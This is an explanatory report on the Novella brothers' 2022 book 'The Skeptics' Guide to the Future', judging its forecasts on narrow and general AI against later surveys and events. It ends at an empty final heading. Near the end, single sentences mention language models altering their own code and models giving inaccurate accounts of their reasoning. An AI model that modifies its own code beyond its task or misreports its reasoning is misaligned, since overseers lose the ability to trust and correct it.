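# The Skeptics' Guide to the Future (2022) on Artificial Intelligence, Robots and Brain-Machine Interfaces

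## What is the book, and what was AI like when it was written?

*The Skeptics' Guide to the Future* (2022), by the brothers Steven, Bob and Jay Novella, is a popular science book about predicting technology. The brothers review the mistakes of earlier forecasters, then make their own predictions about dozens of technologies, from genetic manipulation to faster-than-light travel. The book has chapters on artificial intelligence (AI), robots, and brain-machine interfaces, which are devices that read signals from the nervous system, send signals into it, or both. Grand Central Publishing released it on 27 September 2022, nine weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. The book therefore records what three well-read observers expected of AI just before the public had used a capable chatbot.

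Steven Novella is a clinical neurologist at Yale School of Medicine, and the book's "I" refers to him. He and his brothers Bob and Jay host *The Skeptics' Guide to the Universe*, a weekly podcast that has run since May 2005 and covers science news, pseudoscience, conspiracy theories and paranormal claims. Steven also writes the NeuroLogica blog and is president of the New England Skeptical Society, where Bob is vice president. Jay is chief operations officer of the company behind the podcast. None of their short biographies on the publisher's page for *The Skeptics' Guide to the Future* (2023) mentions research in AI or robotics. Steven's medical training is directly relevant to brain-machine interfaces, but the brothers write about the other two subjects as informed outsiders.

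The "skeptics" of the title belong to a movement that tests claims against evidence and takes a special interest in how people fool themselves. The podcast's hosts published a primer on critical thinking in 2018, and their second book applies the same habits to the future, a subject the brothers love. In the first chapter, which the website Forces of Geek published as *Read An Excerpt From 'The Skeptics' Guide to the Future'*, Novella describes a childhood in the 1960s and 1970s spent waiting for flying cars, moon settlements and intelligent robot servants. The Apollo landings made all of it look close. Fifty years later nobody had gone back to the moon, while the smartphone and the web, which hardly anyone had forecast, were everywhere. Given that history, a forecaster of AI in 2022 had to judge whether to expect delay or surprise.

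### Five parts, from working technology to science fiction

The book has thirty chapters in five parts. The first part covers futurism, the attempt to forecast future technology and society, and lists ten recurring errors that the authors call futurism fallacies. The other four parts are the survey.

| Part | Chapters | Subject | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1–3 | Futurism and its history | Past forecasts and why they failed |
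| 2 | 4–15 | Technology that already exists | Brain-machine interfaces (6), robotics (7), AI (9), self-driving cars (10) |
| 3 | 16–20 | Technology that does not exist yet | Fusion power, mature nanotechnology, space elevators |
| 4 | 21–24 | Space travel | Solar sails, settlements, terraforming |
| 5 | 25–30 | Science-fiction devices | Faster-than-light travel, transporters, uploading consciousness |

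Short pieces of fiction set in the years 2063, 2209, 2511 and 23,744 separate the parts. *The irresistible impulse to predict* (2023), a blog review, calls the book a catalogue of futurist ideas sorted by plausibility, with each part less likely than the one before. Booklist's *Book Review* (2022) likewise describes a range from the likely to the probably impossible.

The book puts AI, robots and brain-machine interfaces in part 2, the most plausible group. This is unsurprising for robots, which factories had used for decades. The AI heading covers both programs that people were already using in 2022 and a machine with the full range of human abilities, which did not exist. Fusion power did not exist as a working source of electricity either, but the book puts it in part 3.

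Quotations from the book, here and below, come from its first three chapters. Chapter 1 comes from the Forces of Geek excerpt, and the publisher's speakers' bureau hosts chapters 2 and 3 on its page for Novella's book. For the chapters on brain-machine interfaces, robotics and AI, this report relies on named reviews and the authors' own accounts of the book rather than the text. Chapter 2 does include a plain statement about general AI, so that forecast can be quoted directly.

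### Three horizons, and climate instead of weather

Chapter 1 divides the future into three periods. In the near future, which Novella puts at ten to twenty years, a forecaster can extend existing trends with a high probability of being right and can count on technology already in development. Forecasting the medium future, from twenty to a hundred years, "gets a lot harder", and Novella advises keeping to the big picture and leaving a generous margin. In the far future, beyond a hundred years, technologies now in their infancy reach maturity. At that distance it may be easy to predict that something will arrive but very hard to predict when. For example, Novella cannot say when "essentially complete" brain-machine interfaces will exist, but he thinks we can imagine what life with them may be like.

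Counted from 2022, the near future ends between 2032 and 2042. By December 2026 only four years have passed, so near-future forecasts are not yet due, and medium-future forecasts have decades to run. Readers can already check whether the direction of change was right and whether anything the authors thought remote has come early. These four years also fall in the period when, according to chapter 1, extrapolation should work best, so a large surprise now counts for more against the method than a surprise in 2090 would.

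*The Skeptics' Guide to the Future* compares predicting technology to meteorology. Nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day far ahead, but overall changes in climate are easier to foresee. Similarly, Novella writes, it is easier to predict that travel will get faster than exactly how cars will work. Even broad trends can mislead. The film *Minority Report*, made in 2002 and set in 2054, gave its characters tiny phones because phones had been shrinking for years, but the iPhone, released in 2007, made people want bigger screens.

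Steven Novella used fusion power to illustrate the comparison in the blog post announcing the book, also titled *The Skeptics' Guide to the Future* (2022). He thought fusion power was unlikely but not impossible within twenty years, "more of a coin-flip" at fifty, and "almost a certainty" at a hundred. He declined to say which design would win. He and Bob had been debating whether magnetic confinement or laser-driven compression would get there first when a third approach, which fires a high-speed projectile at a falling fuel target, surprised them both.

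One strength of that forecast is that it gives odds at three dates, so later readers can score it. Chapter 2 is looser about general AI, calling its eventual arrival "almost a certainty" without giving odds for any year. The comparison with climate is somewhat generous here, because climate scientists attach quantities and dates to their projections, while a forecast that something will happen eventually can never turn out false. The Novellas are deliberately loose. In their summary of *The Skeptics' Guide to the Future* for the Next Big Idea Club, they say that they prefer to describe what is possible or probable instead of announcing what people will have in a given year. Kirkus Reviews (2022) called the result "intriguing if bet-hedging".

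### When the authors stopped writing

It is fair to judge the book's view of AI by what was known in the first half of 2022, a few months before the date on its cover. Novella announced the book on 21 April 2022 and already spoke of the writing in the past tense. Reviewers had the text by 15 June, when Kirkus Reviews posted its review, five and a half months before ChatGPT came out. Booklist's review followed on 5 August, and Publishers Weekly's favourable review, *The Skeptics' Guide to the Future* (2022), on 31 August.

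Dylan Harris, who reviewed the book in 2023, wrote that the authors had been right to warn that events would prove their predictions wrong, and gave the arrival of ChatGPT as an example. At the end of Chapter 3, the authors hope that they will "get more right than wrong" and say that the book will at the very least become part of "the time capsule of futurism".

### Artificial intelligence in the first half of 2022

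In 2022, writers on AI distinguished between narrow and general systems. Narrow AI is built for one task or a limited range of tasks, such as playing chess or recognising faces. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), can do the full range of intellectual tasks a person can, although definitions differ on where the threshold lies. Chapter 2 of the book uses a stronger phrase, "fully sapient" general AI, which suggests a thinking mind as well as wide ability. The difference matters when judging the book later, because a machine could match people at every kind of office work while philosophers still disputed whether it thinks.

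Game-playing programs were the clearest case of narrow AI. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Its successor AlphaZero taught itself Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the one that had learned Go could not play chess. Image generators were newer. OpenAI presented DALL-E 2 in April 2022, the same month Novella announced the book. It could make a picture of almost anything a user described in writing, but it could only make pictures.

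Large language models fitted the label less well. A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers instead of hand-written rules. To produce an answer, the model predicts the next fragment of a word, adds it to the text, and repeats. The best-known model at the time was GPT-3, which OpenAI had introduced in 2020. Its training had a single narrow aim, but people can present many tasks as text to continue, so the same model could draft an essay, translate a sentence or write a short piece of code without separate training for each.

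Skeptic's *Gary Marcus — Rebooting AI* summarises one argument for still calling AI narrow. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, held that the field's achievements had come in closed systems with fixed rules, and that such methods were too narrow for a complex, open-ended world. This description fits AlphaGo exactly but GPT-3 rather badly, since ordinary written language is about as open-ended as anything a computer had been asked to handle.

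The usual complaint about GPT-3 was that it was unreliable. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), the book's co-author Barry Smith granted that GPT-3 could produce convincing results "across many divergent fields". But he said users soon found embarrassing errors mixed in, and then the convincing results began to look like "clever parlor tricks". This was a reasonable description of GPT-3 in August 2022. As an argument about the future it was weaker than Marcus's, because it rested on how often the model failed. Engineers can reduce an error rate, and Smith's remark doesn't show that they would have to invent a different kind of machine to do it.

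Other people were already arguing over that possibility. In the summer of 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker debated on Aaronson's blog what would follow from building much larger versions of models such as GPT-3 and DALL-E. By Aaronson's account, their main disagreement was whether "superintelligence" is a coherent idea at all. Pinker's answer was a strong no, while Aaronson gave a qualified yes. He could not define superintelligence and did not know when AI would achieve it, if ever, but he could think of things an AI might do that would persuade him. An attentive outsider in mid-2022 could therefore find serious people on both sides, and could reasonably call existing systems narrow.

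The Novellas used the same vocabulary. A chemistry teacher's blog review of the book in *Tomorrow's Science Today* (2023) reports that they imagined future narrow AI helping to design synthetic organisms. The review also distinguishes between brain-machine interfaces that send signals from the brain to a device and those that send signals from a device to the brain. An implant that lets a paralysed person move a cursor by intending to move it is the first kind, and a cochlear implant, which turns sound into electrical pulses in the auditory nerve, is the second.

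People continued to call language models narrow AI after ChatGPT was released. In January 2023, about seven weeks after the launch, *The irresistible impulse to predict*, a blog post, classed both DALL-E and ChatGPT as "artificial narrow intelligence", though it described them as very interesting. Its test for artificial general intelligence was whether a machine could, with no human handlers, do research, produce something new and obtain a patent on it.

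## Why does the book say predictions of technology fail?

The Novellas argue that predictions of technology fail because forecasters keep making the same mistakes. In chapter 2, they review old films, novels and newspaper articles about the future and sort the errors into ten "futurism fallacies".

| No. | The error | An example from the book |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Expecting too much soon and too little later | A 1956 film showing self-steering cars in 1976 |
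| 2 | Forgetting that old technology persists | A 1967 film in which people in 1999 dry their hands with infrared light instead of a towel |
| 3 | Assuming that every technology spreads in the same way | Cars replaced horses, but microwave ovens only found a niche |
| 4 | Expecting history to end in lasting peace and plenty | A 1920s film set after the "war to end all wars" |
| 5 | Assuming that today's aims and priorities will last | Forecasts of ever more leisure, when a 2014 poll put the average American working week at 47 hours |
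| 6 | Putting today's people into the future | The all-male starship crew of *Forbidden Planet* (1956) |
| 7 | Expecting the future to be planned | The Segway, which was supposed to change how people get around |
| 8 | Extending existing technology and missing the disruptive one | Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* stories, set in a far future without digital technology |
| 9 | Assuming that the better technology wins | Betamax video had the better picture, but VHS tapes could hold a whole film |
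| 10 | Ignoring how technology changes people's choices | A remark about computer memory attributed to Bill Gates |

The lessons of some of these fallacies conflict. A forecaster trying to avoid the second will expect kitchens and wooden houses to stay much as they are, while one trying to avoid the eighth will expect an upheaval that nobody has thought of yet. Novella concedes that the difficulty is telling which things will change. A reader can nearly always find a fallacy that explains a failed prediction afterward, but the list is less help when making one. The first fallacy does come with a numerical correction.

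### Too much too soon, too little later

Novella blames the first half of fallacy 1 on a habit of treating "the future" as a single period. People then put everything they expect eventually into that period, even in a story set only twenty years ahead. He blames the second half mostly on people expecting progress to run 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. If it doubles at each step and runs 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, they will predict far too little. He adds that problems often get harder as engineers use up the easy solutions, so early progress can lead people to predict too much or too little.

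The roboticist Rodney Brooks put the same error first in his list of seven mistakes about AI. Brooks (2017) credits the futurist Roy Amara with identifying it and illustrates it with GPS. The United States began launching GPS satellites in 1978 to help its forces place bombs precisely, and nearly cancelled the programme several times. GPS now helps to synchronise the American electricity grid and determines which seed farmers' machines plant where. Brooks also noticed that optimists and pessimists can both read Amara's law in their favour. Neither he nor the Novellas say in general where the short term ends, so the law fits technologies that arrive late as well as those that arrive early.

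Novella calls "doubling or even tripling the estimated timeline" a reasonable rule of thumb for correcting predictions, but by the book's own reckoning, one of its main examples falls outside that range. General Motors' 1956 film *Key to the Future* shows a family driving a self-steering car in 1976, twenty years ahead. Doubling that interval gives 1996, and tripling it gives 2016. The book describes the car as "about a half century too early", which points to around 2026, seventy years after the film and three and a half times the original estimate.

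Whether the rule works here depends on what counts as the arrival of the self-driving car. Brooks records that a German university's van drove itself for 20 kilometres on a public freeway in 1987, and that a minivan from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself across the United States in 1995, a year before the doubled date. Cadillac released its hands-free system, Super Cruise, a year after the tripled one. Consumer Guide's *GM Key to the Future video, Cadillac Super Cruise* (2017) points out that Super Cruise relies on cameras and sensors in the car, whereas the film's designers had expected a special road to guide the car.

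But the father in the film takes his hands off the wheel and lights a cigar while his family eats ice cream, and in 2026 Super Cruise does not allow that much inattention. GM's *Cruise down the highway of tomorrow in "Key to the Future"* (2025) reports more than 500,000 vehicles with the system and tells their drivers always to pay attention. The company was still developing a personal autonomous car. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded it to several other American cities. The rule did well for cars that steer themselves, and "half a century" is closer to the truth for cars that need no driver.

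The book's other cases imply different multipliers. Novella judges the technologies in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, including the thinking computer HAL 9000, to be at least fifty to a hundred years premature. The film came out in 1968, so its 33-year forecast should have been two and a half to four times as long. He also says that Asimov's 1964 predictions for 2014, which included a robot housemaid and experimental fusion plants, came at least half a century too early, so that 50-year forecast should have been at least twice as long. However, the book counts one of Asimov's correct predictions as a miss. The passage Novella quotes also predicts large solar power stations in deserts, including in Arizona, where the 280-megawatt Solana station opened in 2013.

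Multiplying a time estimate makes most sense when the work ahead is of a known kind. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, call this "grind", work that enough effort and money will finish, and contrast it with problems that need a new idea. Their example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and they asked how anyone could predict when it would be solved. If general AI needed ideas of that sort, doubling an estimate would not make it much more reliable. In their proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, the organisers hoped that ten people could make a significant advance on problems such as getting machines to use language in two months, an estimate that tripling would have raised only to six months.

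### Doubling, and Kurzweil's law

The book's example of rapid growth contains an arithmetic mistake. Novella writes that processor speeds have doubled roughly every eighteen months and that processors have therefore become "millions of times faster" in forty-five years. At that rate, speeds would double thirty times in forty-five years, which multiplies them by 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. Doubling every two years would give 22.5 doublings and multiply speeds by about six million, which fits "millions".

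Chapter 3 gives the doubling time as eighteen to twenty-four months and applies it to the number of transistors on a chip, the quantity in Moore's law. According to Brooks, Gordon Moore's original figure was one year, and the interval later stretched to more than two. The slip shows how sensitive such forecasts are to the doubling time, since a six-month difference changes the answer about 180-fold, but it doesn't undermine the point about geometric growth.

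Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, generalized from this kind of growth in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). His "law of accelerating returns" holds that the rate of progress in any evolutionary system, including technology, increases exponentially. He concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the then-current rate.

The Novellas accept that technology has been accelerating and probably will continue to, but they doubt that anyone can extend the trend indefinitely. Some technologies hit obstacles they can't get past. Flying cars, for instance, need a lot of energy to stay up, and driving on the ground will always take less. The laws of physics may also stall progress for unpredictable periods. We can study only one technological civilisation, our own, and we are still in the middle of its history.

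Armstrong and colleagues are harsher about Kurzweil's law, though kinder to Kurzweil himself. They imagine history going slightly differently, with a meteor strike that delays the evolution of life or a worse Black Death that ruins Europe. Either would shift the dates that the law is supposed to explain, so they conclude that it is almost certainly wrong. Moore's law holds up much better under the same test, because it is hard to think of a plausible modern world in which computers failed to improve exponentially.

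Armstrong and colleagues also had nine volunteers judge the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's book, split into 172 statements, with two years' grace on the date. The volunteers' verdict was "true" or "weakly true" 42 per cent of the time, which Armstrong and colleagues thought impressive because the claims were often quite specific. Kurzweil's own count was much higher, at 127 right out of 147. Still, 42 per cent is a respectable score for ten-year forecasts, and probably higher than a reader of chapter 2 would have guessed.

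### The technology nobody expected

Novella calls the eighth error the steampunk fallacy, after the fiction in which steam machinery grows ever more elaborate and electronics are never developed. His main example is Asimov's *Foundation* stories, which were written in the 1940s and 1950s and set thousands of years ahead. The technology in them is analog, and by Novella's account the first two books never mention computers. Electronic computers already existed by then, and the American army had shown its ENIAC machine to the press in 1946. So Asimov failed to foresee what an existing invention would become, which is a more avoidable mistake than failing to foresee the invention itself.

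Philco-Ford's 1967 film about life in 1999 came closer. It correctly predicted that people would shop from home, but got the technology wrong. In the film, a wife shops by watching a camera pan across the goods, and her husband pays at a separate console covered in knobs.

Forecasters who try to correct for this by expecting disruption can still pick the wrong technology. In the early 2000s, many people expected hydrogen fuel cells to replace petrol engines, but battery-powered cars overtook fuel-cell cars.

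For AI, this fallacy matters more than any other on the list. Brooks describes the success of deep learning, the method behind the AI advances of the 2010s, as an isolated event that took thirty years to develop and that nobody saw coming. He wrote that more such events might follow, but no law determines how often. This makes the advice to forecasters hard to combine, because the doubling rule always moves a predicted date later, while a breakthrough can bring it forward. The Novellas warn against predicting dates both too early and too late, but they give a numerical correction only for predicting too early.

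### What people do with it

Fallacy 10 is overlooking how a technology affects the people who use it. Novella's example is computer memory. Once people owned personal computers, they wanted to do more with them, which took more memory. The added memory made new uses possible, and those needed still more. A forecaster who assumed that people's wants would stay the same would have missed this growth.

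Predictions can also fail because demand stops growing. Brooks used to impress sponsors of his laboratory with the iPod, whose storage at about $400 doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. At that rate it would have reached 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256. The doubling stopped because the iPod could already hold any reasonable person's whole music collection, and customers no longer asked for more.

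The Segway, a two-wheeled electric platform ridden standing up, belongs here as much as under fallacy 7. Steve Jobs reportedly said it would be "as big a deal as the PC". It worked, but too few people thought it was enough of an improvement over the alternatives to justify the price.

Novella concludes that no particular future is inevitable, which is in tension with his statement earlier in the same chapter that general AI is almost certain to arrive eventually. The two claims are compatible if the ability is nearly certain while its form, date and uses are open. But those are what most people want to learn from a forecast of AI.

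Choices also affect how quickly an invention spreads. Brooks had seen factories still running Windows 3.0, from 1990, because it worked and nobody wanted to risk replacing it. But new software can reach users at almost no cost, so a chatbot can spread much faster than a factory robot.

### Three famous quotations

Novella supports his case with remarks by three inventors and executives who misjudged their own industries. Each remark is more complicated than it appears in the book.

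In chapter 1, Novella quotes Thomas Edison as saying in the 1880s that the phonograph "has no commercial value at all". Baida's *No Slur Intended* traces a similar remark to Robert Conot's biography of Edison. Edison was telling his assistant, Samuel Insull, that nobody would try to steal the machine because it was "not of any commercial value". At the time, the phonograph recorded on tinfoil and sounded poor. Edison had already published a list of its future uses in 1878, which included music, according to History of Information's *Edison Describes Future Uses for his Phonograph*. The remark is better evidence that Edison was discouraged than that he misjudged the phonograph's long-term future.

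The second is Ken Olsen, head of the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, who supposedly said in 1977 that nobody would want a computer at home. *Kenneth Olsen Computer Quote* (O'Toole, 2016) traces the line's fame to a 1984 collection of experts' blunders, which took it from a 1982 interview with David Ahl. Ahl had wanted Digital to sell personal computers, and Olsen had not backed the plan. In a 2017 follow-up, O'Toole credits other researchers with finding more early citations, so the story does not rest on that book alone. Olsen said in 2000 that he had kept computers at home himself and had objected only to a computer controlling everything in the house. He had a reputation to protect, but if his account is true, the remark was sensible.

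Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, denies making the third prediction. The book quotes him as saying in 1981 that 640 kilobytes of memory "ought to be enough for anybody". ABC News' *The Quotable Bill Gates* (2008) gives his reply, "I've said some stupid things and some wrong things, but not that." In *Quote*, a message to a dialect society's mailing list, Shapiro (2010) found a milder version in the magazine *InfoWorld* from 1985, where Gates recalls that when Microsoft set the limit, "we thought nobody would ever need that much memory". If his recollection is accurate, Microsoft did underestimate how much memory people would need, and the example still holds even though the more boastful wording was invented.

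Novella's comparison with his own computer is wrong. He says it has more than 32 million times as much memory as 640 kilobytes, which would be about 20,000 gigabytes. He most likely had 32 gigabytes, which is about 32 million kilobytes, and forgot to divide by 640. The ratio would then be about 50,000.

### Counting the misses

Even if all three quotations were perfect, they could not show how often forecasts fail, because people who collect failed predictions seek them out and rarely reprint dull ones that came true. Chapter 3 does mention some successes. In 1900 the engineer John Elfreth Watkins foresaw colour photographs sent over any distance, though he also expected the letters C, X and Q to disappear. But the book never compares the number of successes with the number of failures, and it judges predictions inconsistently. Chapter 2 treats the video phone as something futurists got wrong,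 because people turned out to prefer texting, while Chapter 3 praises the television newsman Walter Cronkite for predicting video calls in 1967.

Armstrong and colleagues used a fairer sample, a database of 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012. Ninety-five of them gave a date for human-level AI, and the dates looked little better than random guesses. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was about 26 years for both experts and non-experts. More than a third of the dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction, whenever it was made. Many of the dates had not yet passed, but forecasts that disagree so widely cannot mostly be right.

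This supports the Novellas' caution much better than anything Edison said to Insull, but it does not support their rule of thumb of doubling the predicted date. If the dates are close to guesswork, the remedy is a wider range that allows for early as well as late arrival, and doubling a date only moves it later.

Doubters can overreach too. Armstrong and colleagues describe the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider to AI who attacked the field in 1965. He correctly predicted that the optimism of the time would fade and that computers would struggle with ambiguous language, but he was badly wrong to suggest that digital computers might be near their limit.

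Brooks also warned against inferring general competence from one good performance, a mistake that the ten fallacies leave out. When a person correctly says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee, we assume that they also know what shape a Frisbee is and whether anyone can eat one. The image-labelling programs of 2017 could not answer either question. People who overestimate what a program can do now will then make worse forecasts. Brooks's example has since dated, because chatbots can now answer both questions about the photograph. Anyone who had expected the limits of 2017 to last for the next decade would have underestimated the technology.

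### Possible paths instead of dates

Kirkus complains that the book hedges its bets, and it does. In their Next Big Idea Club summary, Novella and colleagues say they prefer possible paths to dates because the decisions of eight billion people will settle which path the world takes. They make firm claims where physics allows it, and confidently rule out gravity generators.

Mapping possible paths is a reasonable way to write about a space elevator, which someone would have to decide to pay for. But forecasters can learn little from such a map, since almost any outcome lies on one of the paths. Armstrong and colleagues write that forecasters do badly without feedback, and that a willingness to make clear predictions that could turn out false is one of the few outward signs of a good forecaster. The doubling rule also can't be applied to general AI in chapter 2, because the rule needs a date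 to multiply and the chapter doesn't give one.

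## How have its forecasts about narrow and general AI held up?

The Novellas were right that AI would be very important and that narrow systems would become powerful. Their view of general AI is harder to judge because it depends on whether such a machine only has to match human abilities or must also have a mind. General AI looks likely to arrive decades before the dates the book implies if matching abilities is enough, but nobody has shown that a machine with a mind exists.

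When they announced the book in April 2022, Novella and colleagues listed AI among the technologies that were "just emerging" and most likely to have a profound impact. Few people following the field would have disagreed. *Tomorrow's Science Today* reports a more specific forecast, that future narrow AI would help to design synthetic organisms. The Novellas thought synthetic life itself was probably a few decades off. In 2025 King and colleagues, in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, described sixteen working viruses with genomes written by an AI model trained on DNA. The viruses infect bacteria, and the researchers used a natural virus as a template, so they were a long way from building an artificial organism. But this is the kind of use the Novellas had in mind, and it came only three years after the book.

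### Possible, almost certain and undated

The weakest of the book's three claims about general AI is that it is possible. Publishers Weekly's review quotes Novella and colleagues as writing that there "does not appear to be any reason" why human-level AI could not be achieved. This was still disputed in August 2022, when Barry Smith was promoting a book that said machines would never reach human-level intelligence.

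In chapter 2, Novella and colleagues go further and call the eventual arrival of "fully sapient" AI "almost a certainty". This also assumes that people will keep working on the problem for as long as it takes. Their third claim is that it is extremely hard to predict when "we will cross that finish line". The metaphor implies that there is a line and that people will know when they have crossed it.

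The book gave no date for readers to dispute, and their complaints were opposite. The chemistry teacher who wrote *Tomorrow's Science Today* in September 2023 understood the book to mean that general AI was within reach, and disagreed. He grouped general AI with sending signals from a device into the brain, as parts of a truly "hard" problem. Language models have since gained a wide range of abilities without anyone solving the brain part of that problem, although his objection may still apply to a machine with a mind. Harris, by contrast, thought ChatGPT had already upset the book's predictions, but did not say which ones.

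### The dates implied by HAL 9000

The only clue to the timing is a remark in chapter 2 that the technologies in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, including the "fully artificially intelligent" HAL 9000, were "at least fifty to a hundred years premature". Counting from 2001, when the film is set, such a machine would arrive between 2051 and 2101. Doubling or tripling the film's 33-year forecast from 1968 gives an earlier range of 2034 to 2067.

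The Novellas did not state either range as a forecast. Their remark also covers cryosleep and a crewed mission to Jupiter, and "at least" sets no upper limit. Still, they would not have written it if they had expected a HAL by 2030.

Some of HAL's abilities were always closer than others. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, HAL beats an astronaut at chess, reads lips, comments on sketches, makes conversation and runs a spacecraft. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, four years before the film is set. In 2016, researchers at Oxford University and DeepMind built a program that outperformed a professional lip-reader. ChatGPT could hold a conversation in 2022 and discuss a picture a year later, but nobody has yet put a language model in charge of a crewed spacecraft.

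### What experts expected at the time

Some AI researchers were much bolder than the Novellas. In May 2022 DeepMind announced Gato, a single model that could do more than 600 tasks, from captioning images to driving a robot. Undark's *The Long, Uncertain Road to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) reported that some computing experts took it as evidence that AGI was close. Nando de Freitas of DeepMind wrote that "it's all about scale now", meaning that the remaining work was mostly to make such models bigger and more efficient. The Next Web's *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI* pointed out that DeepMind itself had not gone that far. Shane Legg, one of the company's founders, had been predicting AGI around 2028 since at least 2011.

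In the summer of 2022, after the Novellas had written their book, the research group AI Impacts asked 738 people who had published at leading AI conferences when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answers gave an even chance of this by about 2060. That date falls inside both of the ranges implied by HAL, so the book's timing was typical of expert opinion.

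AI Impacts repeated the survey in late 2023 with 2,778 researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reported an even chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than the survey of the year before. Even then, the researchers underestimated what AI could already do. They expected it to write simple Python programs in about 2025, but according to *The case for AGI by 2030*, it could probably do so when they were surveyed.

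The surveys also support the Novellas' claim that the date is hard to predict. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some of the researchers when machines would be able to do every occupation, instead of every task. Their answers gave an even chance by 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task, though the two questions describe nearly the same machine. People could therefore still cite surveys for a distant date. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claimed that most surveyed experts put AGI closer to fifty or a hundred years away.

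### How training on text blurred the line

Language models didn't fit the old categories of narrow and general AI. The novelist Robin Sloan, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), explains that engineers had trained every earlier landmark system, from AlphaGo to the protein-modelling program AlphaFold, for a particular purpose, whereas training language models to predict text on a huge scale gave them abilities far beyond text prediction.

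This happened because people have written about nearly everything they do, so training a model to predict text rewards a very wide range of skills. A model will predict the next line of a worked physics problem better if it can do some physics, and the next line of a computer program better if it can follow the program. Nobody has to list these skills in advance, whereas Gato's designers had to supply examples of each of its tasks. Companies later trained language models to follow instructions, rewarded them for correct answers in mathematics and programming, and gave them tools to carry out long jobs.

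Undark's article said that an AGI would not need huge datasets to learn a task. Language models partly meet this condition. Their initial training takes an enormous amount of text, but afterwards a user can often teach one a new task with two or three examples.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes the usual ranking, which puts narrow AI below people, however good it is at its tasks, and AGI roughly level with them. The chatbots of 2023 had no obvious place in this ranking, because they could write a passable essay on almost any subject but miscount the letters in a word. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, quoted in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, compared their arrival to that of a space alien that could talk to us "in an eerily human way". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Science Friday's *What Is AGI* that AGI originally meant a system that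 goes beyond a narrow kind of task. ChatGPT arguably met that definition when it came out. Mitchell dislikes the term, partly because she doubts that human intelligence is general.

Fallacy 8, extending existing technology and missing the disruptive one, fits this episode less well than it seems to, because ChatGPT was disruptive but came from extending existing technology. GPT-3 was already two years old when the book was published. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson recalls that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, seemed to expect someone to discover a revolutionary "key" to it. Instead, researchers kept making neural networks larger, and the networks kept getting better. Aaronson says that hardly anyone predicted this, not even most AI experts, and names Ray Kurzweil as one of the few who did.

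A forecaster who heeded fallacy 8 and waited for a new invention would have missed what happened. The second half of fallacy 1, underestimating growth that compounds, fits better. But the book treats that as a long-term error, whereas the large change in AI came within months. The book also criticises films for showing technology transformed in twenty or thirty years, on the grounds that steady, incremental change is more realistic.

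### What Novella has said since ChatGPT

Steven Novella kept the book's distinction between narrow and general AI after ChatGPT came out. In *AI*, an April 2023 post on NeuroLogica Blog, he called the new models "yet another demonstration of how powerful narrow AI can be". He found their answers generic and soulless, like a video game character's, and said the models were still "dumb and brittle in all the ways that narrow AI is dumb". He thought people were alarmed because they underestimate how derivative their own behaviour is. He wrote that most of us can get through a day without an original thought, so imitating human speech may be easier than we would like to think.

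That is a good point about people, but it weakens his case for calling the models narrow. If people mostly imitate, a machine that can imitate them across the whole range of written language can do much of what they do.

In the same post, Novella applied fallacy 1 to the people who wanted to pause AI development. He argued that a breakthrough makes it seem as if advances will continue at the same pace, and that this "is rarely the case". He mentioned talk of diminishing returns and expected the next stage to consist of fixing flaws and finding uses. This short-term forecast was wrong. He also thought that the black box problem, the difficulty of knowing how a model reaches its answers, could easily be fixed by having the program report on its method. But a neural network has no written method to report, and a model's account of its own reasoning may be inaccurate.

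Novella first estimated when general AI would arrive in *Is the AI Singularity Coming?* (NeuroLogica Blog, March 2024). He was responding to Ben Goertzel, the computer scientist who popularised the term AGI, who expected a superintelligent version within three to eight years. Novella, who described himself as a non-expert who follows the field closely, highly doubted it. He suspected "more like 20-30 years", or 2044 to 2054, and added that AGI would probably come fast and take people by surprise, as language models had.

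Goertzel relied partly on the recent exponential growth of narrow AI. Novella repeated the book's objection to extending such trends, and pointed out that airliners have not become faster in fifty years. He was more impressed by Goertzel's plan to connect many narrow systems so that the output of one becomes the input of another, because he thinks the brain works much the same way. But nobody knew whether general intelligence would emerge from such a network, or how sentience arises in the brain.

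Novella's mention of sentience helps to explain his forecast. He calls language models narrow and "not sentient in a human way" in the same sentence, and he treats the origin of sentience as one of the unknowns in reaching AGI. On that view, a program could learn any number of new tasks and still be narrow. His estimate was also more cautious than the 2030 to 2048 he would get from his own rule of doubling or tripling Goertzel's three to eight years.

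By January 2025 Novella sounded less sure that the alarm about AI was misplaced. In *The Skinny on DeepSeek* (2025), a NeuroLogica Blog post about a cheap Chinese chatbot, he noted that language models could write code and sometimes alter their own. He wondered whether people in twenty years would look back on a naive panic or on "a train wreck in slow motion". He did not give a new date for AGI.

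### Forecasts and abilities in late 2026

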